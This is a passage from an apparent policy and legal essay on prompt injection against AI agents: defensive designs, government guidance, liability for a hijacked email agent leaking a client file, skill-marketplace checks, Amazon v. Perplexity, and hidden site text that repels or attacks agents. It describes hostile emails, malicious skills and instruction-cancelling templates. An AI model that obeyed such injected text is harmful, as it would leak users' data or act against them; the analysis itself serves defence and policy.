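The design works best when the user's request determines the steps. A request such as "Deal with my new mail" does not, because the agent has to read each message to learn what to do. The operator must then either narrow the task or let text written by strangers influence the plan.

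*Operationalizing CaMeL* raises the more technical objection that the restricted Python keeps features of the full language that make a plan hard to analyse before it runs. These features prevent strong guarantees about where information will go. To address this, *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way of stating rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* still recommends CaMeL to companies that can't retrain a model but need control over what it does with untrusted text.

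### Lost usefulness and careless approval

These limits take away abilities that people got the agent for. Under the Rule of Two, the brother who asks about an iPad in OpenClaw's example would have to wait until the owner had checked the reply.

The Australian directorate and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out most work inboxes. They also ask organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency, and to consider whether a repetitive process could be reduced or dropped instead of automated.

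Approval prompts let an agent keep its abilities, but they work only if somebody reads them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 results from an attack. The user will meet a hostile request about once every 250 days, after approving nearly 10,000 harmless ones, and few people would still be reading closely by then. Meta acknowledges that a design that satisfies its rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

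Asking users for approval less often helps, because someone who gets two requests a day instead of 40 has more time for each. The agencies recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and asking for approval where a mistake would do serious harm. The operator still has to be right about which actions can safely go ahead without approval, as the gap in OpenClaw's approval setting showed.

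A confirmation prompt that reads only "Send the reply to Anna?" doesn't protect the user if the danger is in the attachment. A useful prompt shows the actual address and file, taken from the tool call rather than the model's description, because a hijacked model may describe the action falsely.

Some agents work in the background with nobody there to answer. Meta acknowledges that its rule fits these tasks badly and is researching whether a second agent could supervise them, though an attacker might fool that agent too.

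### Official guidance is voluntary

David C's post is advice from a government body, not a regulation. He relates it to a European technical standard for securing AI, and tells buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Part of his concern is that companies adding language models to everything will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already central to many websites and few sites had protected themselves, and it took a decade of leaks to bring better defaults.

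The most detailed official document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it is the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from these five countries, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

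The agencies address some of their guidance mainly to developers and some to vendors and operators. They advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, so that a service can tell which agent is calling. They advise operators to give agents little access and autonomy at first, expand both as the operators gain experience, and withdraw both after failures. Operators should also state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk, but the agencies don't say who that should be.

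A large company could use the document as a checklist, but a small firm would struggle to because the list is very long, sets few priorities and includes measures such as cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. The agencies also concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, so a firm could follow the advice and still not know how secure its agent is.

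NIST, the US standards institute, is working on more specific standards but has finished little that applies to agents. In February it began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which is to produce voluntary guidelines, support open protocols and fund research on how agents prove their identity. It also asked for public comments on security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that security worries are holding back adoption and that established cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting.

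NIST plans two sets of controls for organisations that use agents, one for single agents and one for groups. As of 20 October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered an outline only for predictive AI, which is a different use. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence"; it doesn't imply a more powerful kind of system. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, which is open for public comment until 18 December.

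NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include quickly shutting an agent down, keeping evidence, telling affected parties and notifying the government.

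A footnote excludes from "control incidents" most of the events an email operator would worry about. If an agent acts on a prompt injection, the three agencies consider the attacker to have instructed the action, and they don't treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident. Stealing files through a hijacked agent would still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's existing, separate definition. The distinction is reasonable in principle because an agent that departs from its instructions needs different repairs from one that follows an attacker's, but the operator often can't tell at first which has happened.

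### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

China went beyond advice in March 2026, at least for its own institutions. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes notices that warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some organisations banned certain employees from installing it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Several told staff who already had the software to report it for a security check and possible removal.

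These details come from anonymous sources describing private notices, and two Chinese government bodies did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). It is therefore unclear how many institutions imposed a full ban.

The public warnings are easier to confirm. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, reports that the national cyber emergency centre issued an advisory on 10 March that named prompt injection through web pages as a key threat. A day later, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises. The advice includes installing official updates, strictly limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent as little access as possible.

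*Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, China Services Info, 2026) reports that on 22 March the emergency centre and an industry association followed with longer guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. It adds that users should not install OpenClaw on everyday work computers, run it with administrator rights or use it to process sensitive personal data.

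These measures were not a national ban. The state restricted OpenClaw where it would bear the loss itself, but encouraged it elsewhere. While ministries warned about OpenClaw, local governments in cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on it.

Other governments mostly issued warnings. ThaiCERT reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned organisations against putting experimental agents like OpenClaw on systems with sensitive data. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) acknowledges real productivity gains alongside serious risks. Under guidelines summarised by the law firm Freshfields, companies should keep a register of approved agents and scan their networks for unapproved ones, which they can't limit if they don't know staff have installed them.

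### When a client's file leaks

Suppose a small accountancy firm in the EU rents an email agent from a vendor, whose product runs on another company's model. A stranger's email hijacks the agent, which finds a client's tax file and sends it to the stranger.

Each of the three companies could have prevented this in a different way. The firm could have kept tax files out of the agent's reach, limited it to known recipients or required approval for attachments, provided the vendor offered those settings. The vendor could have made these limits the default and enforced them in the program, where a deceived model can't override them. The model developer could have made the model less likely to comply, but it couldn't have known that this agent could open tax files.

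Contracts will usually shift the loss towards the firm. It has probably promised the client confidentiality, and may have broken that promise even if it took reasonable care. Business software terms commonly limit the vendor's liability to a sum based on the fees and exclude indirect losses, and the developer's terms with the vendor often do the same. If the firm had installed OpenClaw itself, there might be no vendor to claim against. OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software "as is" and disclaims its creators' liability.

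The client never agreed to the vendor's terms, so the liability limit in them doesn't necessarily protect the vendor from the client. The client could claim that the vendor was negligent, but courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant.

A tax file contains personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies. The firm decides why and how to use the data, and must protect it with security appropriate to the risk. After learning of a breach, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the client if the risk is high. A vendor that handles the data on the firm's behalf must inform the firm of a breach without undue delay. A client who suffers harm can claim compensation, and the firm is liable unless it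 proves that it was in no way responsible.

These reporting duties depend on someone noticing the breach, so a firm with poor logs may never learn of a theft or have to report it. They also depend on what the agent took. The theft of a design drawing with no personal data would not trigger them, although the firm's contract might still require it to explain the loss to its client. Reports go to an authority, not to the public, so they may add nothing to the public record of hijacks.

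The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, and most of its duties for organisations that deploy them, apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. An agent that answers an accountant's email would ordinarily fall outside those categories, so the cybersecurity requirements would not apply to it, whenever they take effect.

**Product liability.** The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a person harmed by a defective product need not prove that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component, which might include a model, can also be liable. A criminal's part in causing the damage does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim.

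The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A leaked file is neither destroyed nor corrupted, and loss of privacy alone does not qualify, so the accountant's client would have a weaker claim than a person whose agent wiped their family photographs.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the client could sue in California, none of the three companies could use that defence. The law doesn't decide who is liable, and the companies could still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was more at fault.

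Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports an opinion from China's highest court that providers of software-based generative AI are liable for harm only if they were at fault. Official commentary on the opinion adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as robots.

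### What counts as reasonable care

Where liability depends on fault, a court has to decide which precautions the firm should have taken. Under one approach, known in American law as the Hand formula, a defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it prevented. The figures invented earlier for an inbox agent can illustrate this. The agent reads 200 items a day, or 73,000 a year. If each item has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a hijack, the firm should expect about 0.73 hijacks a year. At €20,000 per hijack, the expected loss is €14,600 a year.

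Suppose checking the recipients of attachments takes an employee five minutes on each of 250 working days, or about 21 hours a year. At €40 an hour, that costs around €830. If the check prevented even half of the losses, it would save €7,300, so skipping it would be careless.

No court could do this calculation with real figures today, because nobody has published a count of hostile messages in private mailboxes and hijacking rates vary widely between tests. Judges may look instead at what experts were telling operators to do at the time, so even voluntary guidance could matter in court. A firm that gave an agent unrestricted access to its clients' files would then have to explain why it ignored the advice of six government agencies.

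A court might also have to decide whether the criminal's act relieves the others of responsibility. The argument that it does is weaker for prompt injection than for an unusual crime, because governments, developers and the press have warned about prompt injection for years. It is stronger if the attack used a technique that was new even to specialists.

### Who should bear the loss

The case for making the firm pay is that it connected the agent to its clients' files and benefited from the time the agent saved. The firm also knows which files are sensitive, and if someone else always paid, it would have little reason to withhold access that the agent doesn't need. On the other hand, a six-person firm can't inspect the vendor's code or test the model, and the government agencies themselves doubt that anyone can validate an agent reliably.

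The vendor controls the program between the model and the mailbox, including its default settings. It sees attacks across many customers, and can spread losses through its prices or insure against them. Sometimes only the vendor can fix a flaw, as with EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers. But a vendor that had to pay for every leak might remove useful features or refuse customers with sensitive data. It also seems unfair to make the vendor pay when a customer has switched off a protection after a clear warning.

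Only the developer can train the model to resist attacks, and one weakness in a popular model exposes every agent built on it. Liability would give developers a reason to reduce hijacking rates and to publish them for each kind of agent. But a developer supplies the same model for sorting recipes and for handling tax files, and can't price the difference in risk without knowing how the model will be used. No developer has eliminated hijacking either, so full liability would work like compulsory insurance, with customers whose uses are harmless paying part of the premium for those whose uses are risky.

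For a packaged product like the one in the example, the vendor has the weakest excuse, because a fixed rule about who may receive a client's file would have stopped the leak whatever the model did. The firm should bear more of the loss if it turned that rule off or gave the agent files it didn't need, and the developer should bear more if it hid a known weakness or published misleading test results. Existing contracts often do nearly the opposite and leave most of the loss with the firm, which has the least technical control. If the firm installs an agent such as OpenClaw itself, it also takes on the vendor's role, so most of the argument for making the vendor pay applies to the firm instead.

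## What platforms owe: hostile content, skill marketplaces and access for agents

Dividing a loss among the firm, the vendor and the model developer leaves out the platform that carried the hostile text. A platform may host posts that agents read, distribute skills that agents install, or admit agents that act for its users. Some do all three. GitHub, for example, hosts bug reports that agents read, owns npm, the registry that delivered the tampered release of Cline, and allows agents to change code through their owners' accounts.

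### Posts that agents read

A forum can examine every post before any agent reads it and track how often each account posts, so some protection is easy to provide. An enforced limit on posts per account would have prevented the burst of 4,999 posts in one minute on Moltbook without hindering legitimate agents. A forum also controls its rankings, so it can keep a suspicious post out of the popular feed without deleting it. But it can't monitor what an agent does on its owner's computer after reading a post.

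Filtering by content has a bigger downside, because it also removes harmless posts. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of malicious posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (both figures are invented). At the 1.48% malicious share that 10a Labs measured on Moltbook, it would catch 1,406 of the 1,480 malicious posts in every 100,000. An agent reading 100 random posts would have about a 7% chance of seeing at least one malicious post, down from 77%. But the classifier would also flag about 1,970 harmless posts, more than half of everything it removed.

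Many of those would probably be warnings, which use much the same words as attacks. *When Agents Talk* sorted nearly 5,000 heavily discussed posts by topic, and the third-largest group, with 113 posts, was about software security, including malicious skills. A forum could limit the damage by hiding flagged posts from agents while a person reviews them.

The same classifier would be almost useless on a platform where hostile text is rare. If one item in 100,000 were hostile, the classifier would raise about 2,100 false alarms for every attack it caught. An ordinary platform such as GitHub therefore has more reason to rely on reports and control over accounts.

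GitHub's terms require a human to open an account. They allow "machine accounts" for automated tasks, but a person must accept the terms for each one and is responsible for what it does. GitHub lets researchers publish attack code for study but forbids them to use the site to deliver an attack. Project maintainers can delete a bug report or temporarily stop newcomers from posting. These controls would have helped Cline only if its maintainers had seen the danger, since they had set up the agent to read reports from strangers.

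Moltbook links an agent to a person by having the owner claim it in a post on the social network X. In June 2026, only about 7% of its registered agents had a verified owner. The site can hold owners responsible only if it refuses posts from agents without one, and even then an X account is weak proof of identity. Ownership can also be a poor guide to blame. If a hostile post hijacks an agent and makes it repost the attack, the owner is responsible for the repost despite being a victim of the original post.

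### Laws written with human readers in mind

The EU's Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, whether a person or an AI agent reads it. A post that tries to make agents hand over passwords could count as illegal content because it may be attempted fraud or computer crime. A prank or a false claim about a software library usually would not.

The Act requires a platform to give people a way to report illegal content, but not to search everything it hosts. A platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows of illegal content and does not act promptly. The Act's strictest duties, including yearly assessments of systemic risks, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act counts people and organisations as users, so a forum could influence millions of agents and still have few users in the legal sense.

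In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what others post, whether or not the readers are human. A victim whose agent obeyed a Moltbook post would therefore struggle to sue Meta for hosting it. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a forum takes little legal risk by deleting suspected injections.

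Section 230 does not protect a platform from liability for its own faults, such as the open database that let outsiders rewrite Moltbook posts. It also does not always protect a platform that fails to warn its users of a danger. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim against a website owner who allegedly knew that criminals were using the site to find victims and did not warn users. A platform that knows of a campaign against agents might face a similar claim, although the victim would still have to show that the platform had a duty to warn.

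Under both laws, a platform's legal position can depend more on what it knows than on what it hosts. A researcher who reports a hostile post to the platform may therefore change that position.

### What skill marketplaces check

A marketplace has a stronger duty than a forum because it offers skills for installation, and an installed skill can influence every later task. It can also act more easily, because it holds the whole package and can delay publication without interrupting a conversation.

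ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, added most of its checks after the malicious skills of early 2026. The table compares its rules from February with those of two older software extension stores.

| Store | Before or at publication | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub (February 2026) | The publisher's GitHub account must be a week old; VirusTotal scans the package | Daily rescans; skills with more than three user reports disappear from view |
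| Visual Studio Code Marketplace | Microsoft scans each package and update for malware and runs it in a virtual machine | The editor uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has confirmed as malicious |
| Chrome Web Store | Google reviews the extension, and usually takes longer if it asks for broad permissions | Google can disable copies that people have already installed |

VirusTotal's scan includes a language model that reads the package, starting with SKILL.md, the file that OpenClaw's installation scanner ignored. In February, ClawHub automatically published skills rated harmless, added warnings to those rated suspicious and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. OpenClaw acknowledged at the time that a carefully written injection might still get past the scan.

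Chrome also requires an extension to contain all the code it runs, and a similar rule would suit skills. If an agent using a skill has to fetch instructions from a web address, the skill's author can change those instructions after the review. A ban on outside instructions would break some useful skills, so a marketplace might instead require skills to use a fixed version of each outside file, and review any new version.

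A small marketplace can have people review every skill. Auth0's figures imply that ClawHub held about 4,000 skills when Auth0 counted the malicious ones. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about four months. But updates would soon add to the work, and reviewers make mistakes. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven and got a malicious update to its browser extension through Chrome's review.

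No review will catch every bad skill, so a marketplace also needs a way to reach people who have already installed one. Removing the listing protects only future users. Automatically deleting the skill from users' machines gives the marketplace considerable power over those machines, but the case for it is strong when an agent can run commands. At the least, the marketplace should tell users what the skill could access, so they know which passwords to change.

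### Amazon v. Perplexity

Platforms must also decide whether to admit agents that act for their users. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is the leading American case on whether a platform may refuse them. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop in a user's Amazon account.

Smith (2026), the appeals judge in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly.

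In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's Comet agent had falsely identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon had blocked the agent in August, and according to the letter, Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the agent identified itself. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, a Perplexity executive had denied that Comet was "agentic", contrary to the company's marketing.

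Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity had covertly entered customers' accounts. It also accused Perplexity of putting their data at risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity replied that passwords stay on the user's device and that users may choose their own assistant, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Battle of the robots*. Keeping passwords on the device protects them from a theft at Perplexity, but a hijacked agent could still order goods in an account that is already open.

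On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company that combined people's social media accounts was liable for continuing to trigger messages on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

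The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. The hacking law applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Smith reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that accessing a computer means gaining entry to it. On the evidence so far, the user, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because the court there had assumed access without discussing it.

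Smith also worried that if Perplexity were committing a crime, a customer who asked Comet to buy shampoo might be helping it do so. A brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) raised the related concern that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Much of what is known about hostile web pages comes from automated collection.

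Amazon's security evidence was thin. Perplexity claimed that it had addressed the reported risks and that Amazon's own expert had not managed to reproduce all of them. Only one example in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Smith called the argument weak, but he was deciding whether Amazon needed an emergency order, not whether Comet was safe. Other researchers have hijacked Comet, and Amazon's general concern about browser agents may be sound even if Amazon did not prove it in this case.

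The ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity covers two statutes and one agent, which runs on the user's own machine. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether different evidence might show that it controls the Assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. He also confirmed that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service.

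Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports, and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint, in which it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law. The courts have so far ruled only on a temporary ban, not on whether Perplexity is liable.

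### Identifying an agent, and the power to exclude it

The dispute centers on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify its software. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves there. It already knows which customer is shopping, because the agent uses that customer's account. But it can't tell whether the customer, the agent or someone who hijacked the agent chose a particular order.

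A label would help Amazon investigate disputed purchases. If many customers using the same agent suddenly bought the same running shoes, Amazon could alert the agent's developer and pause the agent instead of suspending the customers. The developer would also find it harder to blame the customers.

But any program can send a false user-agent string. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence, because a company can sign its agent's requests with a secret key that others don't have. This works best when the agent runs on the company's own servers, because an agent on the user's computer would have to keep the key there, where somebody could copy it.

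A platform can also use the same label to block the agent. Amazon has its own agents, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that it earned $68 billion from advertising the previous year. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest product skips the sponsored ones. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, but its financial interest in excluding agents is a good reason not to let it alone decide which ones are safe.

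Amazon extended the policy on 20 September by blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. TechSpot says Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Both statements could be true, because Meta describes a secure store that holds what users share and lets the agent use that information without seeing it. If this works as described, the model can't reveal a password to an attacker, but Meta's systems still hold it.

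Muse could also test the limits of the August ruling. It runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers might contact Amazon's directly, whereas Perplexity's did not.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Neither comparison fits well. A delivery app is a business between the restaurant and the diner, whereas Comet works inside the customer's existing account. Safari, unlike Comet, does not choose the goods.

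A fairer arrangement would separate identification from permission. Agents would have to identify themselves, and the platform would publish its conditions for admission and apply them to its own agents too. It could still exclude an agent that attackers kept hijacking, but it would have to give that reason. The August ruling does not require Amazon to offer such terms. Without them, identifying an agent honestly mainly makes it easier to block, so developers have a reason not to do so.

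### Instructions that turn agents away

Small sites can't sue Perplexity or build blocking tools like Amazon's, and some plant instructions in their pages to repel agents. Site owners wrote most of the injections found on the public web. Sites usually refuse automated visitors with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages programs may fetch, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that AI agents don't consistently follow it.

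The case for calling such instructions a legitimate refusal starts with the site's owner, who pays for the server, wrote the text, and doesn't have to serve every program that requests it. If agents ignore robots.txt and pose as ordinary browsers, a sentence that only a language model will act on may be the owner's easiest remaining way to refuse them. It does no harm to human visitors, and the agent's operator can avoid it by staying away.

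But the agent is working for someone who may have every right to read the page. A blind person, for example, might use an agent because the site works badly with other software. If hidden text stops the agent, that person won't know why the task failed. A site owner who can return an error message doesn't need to take control of the visitor's software.

The details of the text matter more than the site owner's motive. The verdicts on the following examples depend on whether the text is open about who is speaking and whether its effect is limited to the site's own content. Some of the examples come from templates that Khodayari and colleagues found.

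| What the text does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| States that the site does not allow agents to use its content | A refusal, which the agent can report to its user |
| Asks for a set phrase that reveals an automated job application | Defensible if the employer uses it only to sort its own applications |
| Cancels earlier instructions and declares that the AI has no permission to use the content | A refusal that borrows the operator's authority |
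| Makes the agent send its user to a different website | Interference, because it changes the advice the user receives |
| Lures the agent to a page that never finishes loading | Interference, because it wastes the operator's money |
| Orders the agent to delete files | An attack, whatever the owner wanted to protect |

The third row is the hardest to judge. Khodayari and colleagues found that template on 319 pages across 15 hosts. It is meant only to stop the visit, but it uses the same deception as a theft and may also cancel the user's other instructions. A site owner could get the same result by stating the refusal in the site's own name.

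US hacking law applies only to the most harmful text aimed at agents. It prohibits knowingly sending a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Text that makes an agent delete its user's files could fit that description, but a notice that turns the agent away would not, because it damages nothing.

Amazon openly refuses access to Muse. It shows the customer a pop-up saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Customers may dislike the policy, but they can see who is refusing them and can still shop without the agent.

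Hidden instructions will also become less useful to site owners as models improve, because a model trained to ignore an attacker's hidden instructions will ignore a site owner's too. Developers could make an exception for text that asks an agent to leave, but attackers would exploit it. A seller could post such a request in a rival's product reviews to hide the product from shopping agents. An agent should therefore accept a refusal only if it comes from somewhere the site's owner controls, such as robots.txt or the server's own response. The agent's developer has to make it respect those refusals.
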